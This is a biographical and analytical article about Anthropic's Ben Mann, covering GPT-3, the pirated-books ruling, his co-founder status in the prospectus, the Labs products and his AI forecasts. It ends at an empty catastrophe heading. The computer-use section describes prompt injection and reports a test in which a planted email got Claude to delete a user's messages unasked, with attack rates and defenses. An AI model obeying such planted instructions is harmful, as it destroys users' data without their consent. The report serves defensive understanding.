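# Ben Mann of Anthropic: his work on GPT-3 and Claude products, and his views on AI risk

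## Ben Mann's career and his standing at Anthropic

Ben Mann is a software engineer who helped build GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described in 2020. He has worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, since its founding in January 2021. He now leads Anthropic Labs, the company's arm for experimental products, with Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram. His account of his career comes mainly from a July 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, a show about building technology products. Alan D. Thompson published a machine-made transcript of the interview under the title *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025).

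The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time, and also the companies that train them. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people want it to. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, though Mann uses the word loosely.

Mann grew up reading a lot of science fiction, much of it about galaxy-spanning civilisations helped by thinking robots, and he says the idea of thinking machines was never a large leap for him. Around 2016 he read *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about how hard it would be, with the training methods of the time, to ensure that an AI system shared or even understood human values. The book made the problem real to him, and he says he immediately decided he had to join OpenAI, then a tiny, little-known laboratory. He knew of it only because a friend knew Greg Brockman,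 its chief technology officer.

He also worked at Area 120, Google's incubator for experimental products, and spent a couple of months at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety think tank. He gives no dates for either job or for his arrival at OpenAI, so it is hard to tell how quickly he acted on what he had read. When he joined OpenAI, it was still unclear how to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do whatever people can do). He remembers one idea was to have many agents fight each other on a simulated desert island. Then in 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that only continued text, and Mann concluded that this was the route to AGI.

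### GPT-3

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3 had 175 billion and learned from 570 gigabytes, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers. The two models had much the same design, and participants in the discussion found it remarkable that size alone had brought new abilities.

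GPT-3's most important ability was learning a task from the prompt. Until then, engineers who wanted a language model to answer trivia questions or translate fine-tuned a general model by training it further on thousands of labelled examples of that task, which changed its parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, skipped this step. They wrote a handful of worked examples into the prompt, such as English sentences each followed by its French translation, then added one more English sentence and let the model continue, without changing its parameters. The model's input window held about 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), enough for 10 to 100 examples.

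The team gave GPT-3 an instruction with no examples ("zero-shot"), with one, or with as many as would fit ("few-shot"). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 68.0% to 71.2%. The few-shot score matched or beat those of the best fine-tuned systems that also had to answer from memory. On Natural Questions, another question set, GPT-2 had scored 4% without fine-tuning, and GPT-3 scored 29.9% with examples in the prompt. The team also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and found that the benefit of examples often grew with model size. This trend is the paper's strongest evidence for the claim in its title. But GPT-3 did poorly on some reading-comprehension sets and on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and few-shot results generally trailed those of fine-tuned models.

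The GPT-3 paper lists Mann second among its 31 authors and marks him, Tom Brown, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah as equal contributors. Its contributions statement credits him and several others with implementing the large models and their training infrastructure, and with running the pre-training experiments. He and Alec Radford collected, filtered and deduplicated the training text and measured how much it overlapped with the tests.

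A model that has seen a test's questions during training can score well by recall, so the team had tried to remove such passages from the training data. Their later analysis of the overlap found that a bug had made the filter fail on long documents such as books. Training the largest model had taken about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and repeating it would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues therefore dropped several benchmarks from the paper, and left out or marked with an asterisk other results that they thought contamination might have inflated. To their credit, they disclosed this in the paper, and they judged the effect on most of the remaining scores to be minimal.

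"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, won an Outstanding Paper award in 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Five of Mann's co-authors (Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei) soon left OpenAI with him to start Anthropic.

Mann says in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* that his demonstrations to Microsoft helped OpenAI raise a billion dollars, and that he handled the transfer of GPT-3 to Microsoft's systems so the company could offer it through Azure, its cloud service. Microsoft announced that investment in July 2019, ten months before the GPT-3 paper, so the demonstrations were probably of earlier models. His own account is the only evidence here for either task.

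### Leaving OpenAI

Mann left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with the group that founded Anthropic. Explaining why on the podcast, he said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used to speak of three tribes in the company (safety, research and startup) that had to keep one another in check. Mann thought this was the wrong approach because OpenAI's stated mission was to make the transition to AGI safe and beneficial, so safety was supposed to be the whole company's purpose rather than one faction's concern. He recalls a good deal of tension, and a feeling that safety was not the top priority when the aims conflicted.

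Mann allowed that someone who expected safety to be easy, or thought the chance of a very bad outcome vanishingly small, might reasonably have acted as OpenAI's leaders did. The people who left thought otherwise, and wanted an organisation that could do frontier research and still put safety first. But Mann named no particular decision that OpenAI got wrong. He gave a judgement about its priorities about four and a half years after leaving, and had spent all of that time at a competitor. His account explains why he left, but it is weak evidence about how OpenAI handled safety in 2020.

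Accounts also differ on who left with him. Mann described the group as basically the leads of all the safety teams at OpenAI. Lenny's Newsletter, in its notes for the episode *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, wrote that he left "with the entire safety team", which would be a much larger group. Mann's version is preferable because the notes are promotional copy for the conversation in which he made the narrower claim, but his version is still a participant's rough description.

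### Work at Anthropic

Mann estimates that he has held about 15 roles at Anthropic. He ran security for a while, managed the operations team while the company's president was on leave, crawled under tables to plug in display cables, and tested the office building for ways an intruder might get in. He also started the product team and later Labs, which he calls his favourite of these roles.

He also did research, at least in the early years. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early Anthropic paper on making a language model helpful, honest and harmless, lists him as an author. So does *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which used people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. He is also a co-author of *Constitutional AI* (2022), which introduced the company's method of having a model criticise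 and rewrite its own answers by written principles. All three papers have long author lists, which do not show how much of the work was his.

That phase was over by July 2025. The podcast's host introduced him as the technical lead for product engineering who spent most of his time on aligning AI. Later in the conversation, Mann said that he no longer did AI research and worked on product. The two descriptions are compatible only if product work counts as alignment work, and Mann more or less believes that it does.

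### The downloaded books

Mann's work on training data at Anthropic figured in a copyright infringement lawsuit that the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson filed against the company in August 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), dated 23 June, sets out the facts of the case. In January or February 2021, within weeks of the company's founding, Mann downloaded Books3, an online library of 196,640 books. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis, a pirate collection. The order states that he knew both sets of copies were pirated. In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more copies from the Pirate Library Mirror, but the order does not name Mann in connection with that download. The three downloads totalled more than seven million copies.

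Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but the judge wrote that it preferred to avoid what Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had called "legal/practice/business slog". The company later grew wary, for legal reasons, of training on pirated books, but kept the files. From 2024 it bought millions of print books, many second-hand, and had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages.

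The judge, William Alsup, ruled that training Claude's models on the books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission, because he found that use "exceedingly transformative". This was the question that mattered most to the AI industry. Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, since each scan merely replaced a paper copy the company already owned. But keeping pirated copies in a permanent, general-purpose library was not fair use, and Mann had a direct part in that conduct.

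The order was a summary judgment ruling, in which a judge decides a legal question without a trial. Because Anthropic had asked for the ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California had to rely on undisputed facts and draw any inferences in the authors' favour. The order's account of what Mann knew is a judge's reading of the record under those rules, and no jury ever weighed it. Anthropic was the only defendant, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books.

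Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. It paid the first of two instalments of $450 million on 19 August 2026, according to a status report by the authors' lawyers listed in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The second is due by 25 September 2027.

### Co-founder or not

While describing the downloads, the judge called Mann "another Anthropic cofounder". Lenny's Podcast used the same title a month later. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company must submit to US regulators before it sells shares to the public. In *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, Dina (2026) pointed to a footnote on page 248 that describes Mann as "often referred to as a co-founder" and confirms that he has been with the company from the start. According to the footnote, all other mentions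 of co-founders in the prospectus exclude him.

The co-founder title matters because the prospectus gives the co-founders it names control of most shareholder votes, which they hold through their own company, the Founder LLC. Mann is not a member of the LLC, whose members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark.

The Founder LLC owns the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the voting power on matters that go to stockholders generally but no claim on profits or assets. Ordinary investors hold Class A shares, which have one vote each but together never carry more than 49.9% of the voting power, however many are issued. The LLC's members decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of the seven are enough, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Those four can pass a proposal that needs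 a simple majority even if every other shareholder opposes it.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained that the Class F share follows the split among Class A voters if the members cannot reach a majority. New stock cannot dilute it, and it lapses only once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the LLC for 90 days. Because the vote does not depend on how much ordinary stock a member owns, the founders can give away nearly all their shares and keep their say. They currently own about 240 million shares each, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*.

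The one large exception to this control is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust elects a majority of the board through its own special class of shares, and the Class F share has no vote on those seats. How much the trust restrains the founders is debatable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing to mean that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

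Employees take part through another special class, Class E, which carries votes only on certain limited matters. Anthropic planned to issue it to its staff, "excluding our co-founders". The prospectus does not count Mann as a co-founder, so on a plain reading he would be grouped with the employees. He would then have a small say in the company's governance, but no part in deciding how the founders' 50.1% is cast.

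An Anthropic spokesperson told the San Francisco Standard, which first reported the omission, that Mann's role had not changed and that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". The company's own usage has varied, according to Dina's account of the Standard's reporting. Dario Amodei said at a Bloomberg event in 2024 that Anthropic had seven co-founders, and a company video that December, billed as a conversation with the co-founders, featured seven people. Mann was also missing from the leadership page that Anthropic created in August 2026, but on 14 October, twelve days before the filing, the company called him "cofounder Ben Mann" when it opened an office in Singapore.

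Anthropic's chief executive was already leaving somebody out when he counted seven in 2024, so the footnote is unlikely to reflect a demotion in the autumn of 2026. Wise reports that Anthropic said it considers the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but this does not explain why Mann, who was there from the same month, is not among them.

The press has mostly followed the prospectus. In late November 2026, the week after Anthropic went public, The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) profiled the company's "seven multibillionaire co-founders", each with a stake worth more than $20 billion.

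## How he built Anthropic's product team and Labs

Anthropic began as a research company with no product. Mann says in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* that he built its product team from nothing and persuaded his colleagues that research alone was not enough. He told Business Insider much the same in 2026. *Anthropic Labs揭秘* (2026), 机器之心's Chinese account of that interview, says that in those early days the company was discussing whether charitable funding could keep paying for advanced AI research.

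Both versions come from Mann. Dianne Penn, who joined in 2023 as Anthropic's first technical product manager, confirms how small the operation was. In the Lenny's Podcast episode *Anthropic’s first technical PM on token maxing, the jagged edge* (2026), she recalled five product engineers, one of whom handled the whole business of selling API access, which lets other companies' software call Claude. Her account is consistent with his, but it doesn't establish how much of the persuading he did.

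Penn thinks a joke version of Claude convinced Anthropic's staff that they could quickly turn a research result into something people could use. In 2024 the company's researchers found a pattern inside Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in every answer, even a spaghetti recipe. Engineers, designers and researchers had a public version running within 24 hours, though Penn guesses that only about 2,000 people saw it.

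### The founding of Labs

Mann set up a team, Labs, to do this deliberately. Field (2026) reported in *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator* that it began in mid-2024 with two members. Mann had read about Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, and had worked at Google's Area 120, which he joined in 2018. He first hired an experienced manager who had worked at Airbnb, and they then wrote rules for how an idea should move from prototype to product. By July 2025 the team was called Frontiers, and by January 2026 it was Labs again.

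On 13 January 2026 Anthropic announced that it was expanding Labs. Mike Krieger, who had been chief product officer for about two years, left that role to build alongside Mann, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Labs*. Ami Vora, who had joined at the end of 2025, took over the main product organisation, working with Rahul Patil, the chief technology officer. Krieger became a "member of technical staff" and reported to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

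Krieger and Mann probably lead Labs together, though sources differ. Field wrote that they would lead it jointly. 机器之心 called Mann the head and mentioned Krieger as one of the people involved. Webex's event page *Enterprise & AI* called Krieger "Lead of Anthropic Labs", but it still described him as chief product officer, so it is weak evidence.

### From prototype to product

Labs has about 20 people, and they come and go. Mann looks for people who have founded a company and also worked at a large one, where they saw how things run at scale. Penn, now head of product for research and Labs, also cares about temperament. Members have to act like the founder of a project that the team may well stop, which she says is hard on people who have worked hard on it.

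A project, or "bet", can start with a tip from a researcher who has noticed a new model getting better at something. One engineer may then build a prototype alone. Penn says the team tries to stay committed to the general area while being willing to change or drop a particular prototype, because the team may correctly predict a kind of product but get its form wrong. Colleagues and early users outside the company try the prototype while it is still rough.

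About every two weeks, the team decides whether to continue each project or change direction. Members drop weak projects or move the useful parts into other ones, and some abandoned work ended up in Claude's Chrome extension. They set other ideas aside until a model one or two generations later makes them worth another try. Once a successful project needs more than about four people, it usually "graduates" from Labs and gets its own team. This keeps Labs from spending all its time maintaining old products.

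*70%项目注定被砍*, another Chinese account of the Business Insider interview, by 李, reports that Mann puts the success rate at 20 to 30%. He did not define success, so it is unclear how he would count a failed prototype whose best feature survived in the Chrome extension. The figure shows that he expects most bets to fail, but it would be a poor basis for comparing Labs with other incubators. Still, the company seems to like the results, since Mann says that other product engineering teams at Anthropic have now set up their own groups to make bets.

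Researchers also learn from products what the models can't do. Labs pressed them to improve an audio model's understanding of Amharic, an Ethiopian language. Work on Claude Design, a tool for visual work, made the company more interested in the quality of Claude's visual output. Mann describes the aim as enlarging AI's "action space", the range of things a model can do in the world.

Penn gave an example of this feedback from before Labs existed. Customers complained that Claude 2 was bad at following instructions, which was too vague for a researcher to act on. She asked them for the exact prompts and replies, and found that about 80% of the complaints were about badly formed JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. She suggested starting with 30 or 40 of these failures, each paired with the right answer, as a test to run on every new version of Claude. The score is now close to 100%.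 The fix mattered because a model that can't write valid JSON can't reliably operate other software, and most of what Labs later built depends on Claude doing so.

### Building for the next model

Mann sums up the team's approach as "Don't build for today." He wants the team to design products for the model that will exist in six months or a year, because he expects that whatever works 20% of the time now will soon work 100% of the time.

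He bases this on research by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates the task length (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it put this "time horizon" at a little under an hour for the best model it had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the horizon would have reached roughly seven hours by December 2026. The strongest agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

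So Mann was right about the direction. But METR's headline horizon is the task length at which a model still fails half the time, and the tasks it can do dependably are much shorter. Although the trend is a reason to expect models to handle longer tasks, it doesn't show that any particular feature will go from 20% to 100%, let alone within a year.

Penn was more careful about timing. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, she said, but individual abilities can appear abruptly, and nobody knows which model will have them. A team that builds ahead will therefore sometimes build too early. Labs can accept this because one engineer loses only a few weeks and sets the idea aside. A company that put 50 people on each bet would lose much more work by following Mann's rule.

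### Claude Code and the Model Context Protocol

The method earned its reputation with Claude Code. In Thompson's machine transcript, Mann says that "Claude" came out of Labs, but he must have meant Claude Code, since Claude is older than the team. eWeek's *Anthropic Makes Leadership Changes for Labs Expansion* quotes a post in which Anthropic called Labs "the team behind Claude Code, MCP, and Cowork".

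Before the work began in late 2024, researchers told Mann's team that new models looked promising at agentic coding, which is carrying out a programming job over many steps instead of suggesting the next line. Mann gave the project to Boris Cherny, who had just joined. Cherny proposed a tool for analysing code, but Mann told him to aim higher. Cherny's prototype, which could write, edit and run code, became popular inside Anthropic, and the company released a preview in February 2025.

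The tool ran in a terminal, the plain text window where programmers type commands. This was an odd choice when most AI coding help was autocomplete inside an editor. Mann reasoned that programmers would not stay in their editors forever, and that an agent should be able to do everything a software engineer does. A terminal can run on a laptop, on a remote machine, or inside GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a code repository, so the same tool could work in all of them. A small team also doesn't have to build a graphical interface for a terminal tool.

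Claude Code's launch gave little sign of how fast it would grow. The programmer Simon Willison recalled that it was originally just a bullet point on an Anthropic news page. Anthropic says it went from research preview to billion-dollar product in six months. That slightly overstates the pace, because the six months run from the general release in May 2025, three months after the preview, and the billion was annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve). The growth was still very fast. Around the product's first anniversary, Lenny's Podcast reported that daily users had doubled in the past month. Meaghan Choi of Anthropic later told The Product Podcast that Claude Code "made $2.5 billion" in its first year, which is probably also an annualised figure.

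Mann spotted the opportunity, picked Cherny as the engineer and rejected the first idea as too modest, but Cherny built Claude Code. *拆解Anthropic*, a Chinese analysis by 深流研究所, describes Claude Code as a personal tool that grew into an official product, which gives more weight to engineers' own experiments than Mann does. Both accounts can be true, and it's natural for a manager to remember his own part.

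The models also deserve much of the credit. Penn argued that Claude Code would not have spread as it did without Claude Opus 4.5, and that the model depended just as much on the product, which let people feel what the model could do. But Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025, the same month Claude Code reached its first billion, so her argument better explains what happened in 2026 than the first billion. Cherny still runs Claude Code, within a larger group under Fiona Fung that also includes Cowork, according to *Building the most AI-pilled engineering team in the world* in Lenny's Newsletter.

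Labs also produced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. Without a standard, every maker of an AI assistant has to write a separate connection to every calendar, database or code repository. With MCP, the owner of a database can write one connector that works with any assistant that supports the protocol. Anthropic reported 100 million monthly downloads of MCP in January 2026. Sequoia Capital's *Anthropic's Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang* describes how Anthropic handed the standard to the industry, so competitors' agents can use it too.

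### Holding back computer use, then releasing it

Computer use lets a model operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving the cursor, clicking and typing. Anthropic released it to developers through the API in October 2024. Mann said in July 2025 that the company had also built a consumer prototype but "couldn't figure out how to meet the safety bar", so it kept the feature to the API, where companies were using it safely for jobs such as automated software testing. He offered this as evidence that Anthropic was not simply chasing attention. A month earlier, on No Priors' *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028* (2025), he had warned that the agent might expose a user's passwords or do something that nobody could undo.

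The hardest problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In one of Anthropic's tests, an email claimed the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking.

Anthropic opened a trial of its Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, about five weeks after Mann's interview appeared. In earlier tests with 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack, new protections had cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. Users had to give the extension permission site by site and confirm risky steps such as purchases. Anthropic also blocked it from some categories of site, including financial services, and trained classifiers to spot suspicious instructions. In November the company reported a success rate of about 1% for attacks on Claude Opus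 4.5 in the browser, though that test used a different attacker, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic said that even 1% was a meaningful risk.

These figures are in some tension with something else Mann said in July. He thought that "we need to basically solve safety" for an agent to use all the credentials on a person's computer. Anthropic had not solved safety five weeks later, when it released a narrower product to a small group, limited what the agent could do, and published the failure rate. I think that was a defensible way to learn about real attacks, but one attack in nine was still getting through when the trial began. Evidently, a restricted trial could meet the safety bar he described well before the underlying problem was fixed.

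Cowork followed on 12 January 2026, also as a research preview. It brought the same sort of agent to the desktop for people who don't write code. The agent works in folders the user chooses, which limits the damage a mistake can do, but it can still delete files in any folder it has permission to edit.

### Claude Design and what comes next

Anthropic launched Claude Design as a Labs product in April 2026, in a research preview for paying subscribers. It lets people make designs, prototypes and slides with Claude, and the company aimed it partly at founders and marketers who have ideas but no design training. By September it had moved from Labs to its own team.

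It also put Anthropic in competition with companies such as Adobe and Figma. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Business Insider that Anthropic is walking a tightrope, because its new tools may replace software that its business customers already use. This problem grows as Labs succeeds, because software companies that buy access to Claude have to wonder whether Labs' next project will be a version of their own product.

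Mann wants Labs to go beyond office software and contribute to advances in biology and clean energy storage, fields where two weeks is rarely long enough to find out whether an idea works.

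## His forecasts of superintelligence, job losses and catastrophe

Mann's rule is to build for the next model, which he expects to be much better. On Lenny's Podcast in July 2025 he went much further, predicting superintelligence within a few years and an economy where labour costs almost nothing. He also gave a numerical estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

### The 2028 date

The episode opens with a clip in which Mann gives an even chance of "some kind of super intelligence" by about 2028, but that sentence doesn't occur in the interview. In the full answer, according to *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, he says that he mostly defers to "the superforecasters" (people with unusually good records at predicting events) and that their forecast is now about 2028. He himself gives an even chance within "a small handful of years", which from July 2025 could also mean 2029 or 2030. The clip seems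 to join two halves of this answer. Still, he didn't object when the host then talked about 2027 or 2028, and a month earlier No Priors had put the 2028 question in the title of its episode with him.

It is less clear which forecasters he meant. In the machine transcript, he names Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. But he then jokes that the forecasters kept an out-of-date name because they had already bought the domain, which fits only *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence that a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In *Benjamin Mann on Anthropic and AGI* (2025), a summary of another transcript, he cites *AI 2027*, so the mistake may have come from the transcription software rather than from him.

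The two sources were years apart. The table shows when each gave an even chance of AGI.

| | February–April 2025 | October–November 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | April 2030 | June 2033 | September 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (*AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2030 | December 2030 |
| Eli Lifland (*AI 2027*) | 2031 | 2035 | January 2035 |

The first Metaculus figure comes from the site's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The second appeared beside a related question by Metaculus user Anthony (2020), and Longterm Wiki kept a copy of the third. The other two rows come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

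Mann's date of 2028 was therefore the same as Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began drafting the scenario in January 2024, and it slipped to 2028 shortly before publication. His co-author Lifland already had a median of 2031, and had moved it to 2033 by the month of Mann's interview. The group says it was never confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, which was only its single most likely year. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the most likely year can be well before the median. All of these dates are for AGI, and superintelligence in the strict sense would come later.

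The forecasts have since shifted back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group later estimated that real progress had run at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

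It is sensible for someone with no special forecasting method to defer to forecasters, but he still has to decide which ones to trust. Mann relied on a forecast with one of the earlier dates. Epoch AI, a research group, compared people's predictions of AI progress in 2025 and found that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

Dina reported that Mann signed a letter from AI insiders to the US government in July 2026, but he does not appear to have given any newer dates or probabilities for his forecasts.

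### Why he expects it so soon

Mann said that claims of a plateau come up about every six months and have never been true. One of his reasons for rejecting them was that scaling laws, the name for the smooth fall in prediction error that Penn described, were still holding. He was surprised that the pattern had held over so many orders of magnitude, since many laws of physics don't hold over 15.

The curve is a power law, so each improvement requires multiplying the computing power. For example, if error were proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is computing power, ten times the computing power would multiply the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. If a better design changed the exponent to −0.1, the same tenfold increase would cut the error by 21%. Mann made this point about transformers, the design behind today's language models, which have a better exponent than earlier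 networks.

He said that predicting text was no longer enough by itself, and that developers had to scale up reinforcement learning for the laws to keep holding. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. He compared this to the chip industry's shift from measuring how densely transistors fit on a chip to measuring how much computation fits in a data centre. "You have to change the definition around a little bit," he admitted. This weakens his argument, because a law measured on text prediction is little evidence that a different kind of training, scored on different tasks, will follow an equally regular curve.

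He had begun his answer by saying that new models used to come out once a year and now come out every one to three months. This is also weak evidence, because a company can release models more often by making each improvement smaller. His point that models now max out new benchmarks within 6 to 12 months is stronger evidence.

He named chips, data centres and the power to run them as the main bottleneck to progress. Ten times as many chips might not make progress ten times faster, he said, but would speed it up significantly. He put the industry's capital spending at around $300 billion a year and doubling annually, so two more doublings would take it to $1.2 trillion. He ranked good researchers next, since they find the better exponents.

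One of his extrapolations doesn't work. He said that the cost of a given amount of intelligence had fallen tenfold, and that if this continued, three years would bring "1000x smarter models for the same price". Three tenfold cuts would make today's intelligence a thousand times cheaper, but that doesn't imply models a thousand times smarter. On the illustrative curve above, using the whole saving to buy a thousand times more computing power would lower the error by 29%.

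He also saw no barrier to models improving themselves, provided they can run experiments and learn from the results. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代* (2026), a Chinese version of an interview from that year, Dario Amodei said AI was increasing research productivity by 20 to 30%, and that this figure was rising, but he did not expect any single moment when it would run out of control.

### The economic Turing test

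Mann tends to avoid the term AGI and prefers "transformative AI", which he would recognise by its effect on society and the economy. To measure this, he borrowed the economic Turing test, in which an employer contracts an agent for one to three months to do a particular job, then decides whether to hire it. If the employer hires the agent and it turns out to be a machine, it has passed for that job.

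He then proposed a basket of jobs, like the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation, and weighted each job by money. Transformative AI arrives when machines pass for about half of the total. Here is an invented economy of 100 workers:

| Job | Workers | Pay each | Total pay | Does the AI pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 40 | $30,000 | $1.2 million | No |
| Electricians | 25 | $48,000 | $1.2 million | No |
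| Customer service agents | 15 | $40,000 | $0.6 million | Yes |
| Accountants | 10 | $90,000 | $0.9 million | Yes |
| Software engineers | 10 | $150,000 | $1.5 million | Yes |

The AI passes the test for jobs that account for $3.0 million of the $5.4 million total pay, or 56%. That clears Mann's threshold, although the AI can't do the jobs of 65 of the 100 workers. If it failed at accountancy, the share would drop to 39%. Mann said the exact threshold doesn't matter much.

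The weights are a bigger problem than the threshold. If a machine can do an accountant's job for very little money, accountants' pay will probably fall, which would shrink their share of the basket, so the measure would have to use wages from some earlier date. The test also suits remote work best, because in a physical job the employer would see that the worker was a machine. Mann thought robots might become useful within a couple of years, though. He mentioned humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree that cost about $20,000 and can do a standing backflip, but said they lacked intelligence.

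When the host asked him to define superintelligence, Mann returned to this test. That makes his 2028 forecast much easier to meet, because superintelligence usually means something far beyond the best humans, while a machine that employers would hire for half of all paid work might be no better than an ordinary competent professional.

He offered world economic growth above 10% a year as another marker, against about 3% at the time. He then wondered what life would be like if world output doubled every year, but that would take growth of 100%. At 10%, output doubles in about 7.3 years, and at 3% in about 23. Growth of 10% would still be extraordinary. Mann expected the effects of superintelligence to take some time to spread and to reach some places sooner than others, so growth could stay ordinary for a while after machines had passed the jobs test.

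No one seems to have run the economic Turing test across a basket of jobs. The nearest substitute is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's.

Mann's test is harder in some ways. A freelance project comes with a brief and ends on delivery, while someone on a three-month contract also has to work out what the employer wants, remember what people agreed weeks ago and cope when the plan changes. The index also counts projects, so it can't be read as a share of the economy's pay.

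### Jobs

Lenny's Newsletter promoted the episode with the line that Mann "believes 20% unemployment is inevitable", but in the interview the host raised that figure, attributing it to Amodei, and Mann neither repeated nor endorsed it. The host also attributed to Amodei a forecast that AI would take about half of white-collar jobs, but the article linked in the newsletter's notes is about half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs. Amodei was still giving a version of that warning in November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026).

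Mann expected two kinds of unemployment, one where workers lack the skills the economy needs and another where their jobs disappear. But in the near term he predicted "a massive expansion of the pie". AI would let the same people do much more, and he had never met a manager at a growing company who didn't want to hire. He expected "a lot of displacement" in lower-skilled jobs and in those with little headroom, meaning work that can't be done much better than it already is. He doubted that even capitalism would look the same in twenty years, and he expected AI to eventually replace him too.

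His examples of expansion were customer service and programming. Fin, a customer service agent made by Anthropic's partner Intercom and a sponsor of the episode, was resolving 82% of queries without a human, which left staff free for difficult cases they would once have dropped. On the Claude Code team, according to *Benjamin Mann on Anthropic and AGI*, Claude was writing about 95% of the code, and Mann preferred to say that the team now wrote 10 or 20 times as much. The two statements agree only if engineers still write as much by hand as before, so that their 5% equals the old output and the total is 20 times larger. Writing more code also doesn't necessarily produce more useful software.

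Anthropic's later data mostly support him on expansion. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. The same employees produced more as they took up new AI tools, so hiring better people doesn't fully explain the rise. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. People's attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

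But Wilmers and colleagues also found that junior posts made up a smaller share of technical hiring. This counts against Mann's account, because junior engineers are not low-skilled workers. Anthropic is also a poor guide to the wider economy, because a company growing this fast can automate a lot of work and still need more people.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of Wilmers's co-authors, wrote in July that he did not see a "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). That fits Mann's expectation that expansion would come before mass displacement. But the hiring at Anthropic suggests that the first losses may fall on people early in their careers, including in skilled work, which Mann did not predict.

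His long-run view is common at Anthropic. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the company's surveyed staff think AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by the end of the decade. Only 5% of US workers expect the same of their own jobs. Some colleagues go much further than Mann, including Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher who expects superhuman AI by the end of 2027 and thinks it could leave almost everyone permanently unemployable, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* (2026).

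### The chance of a catastrophe

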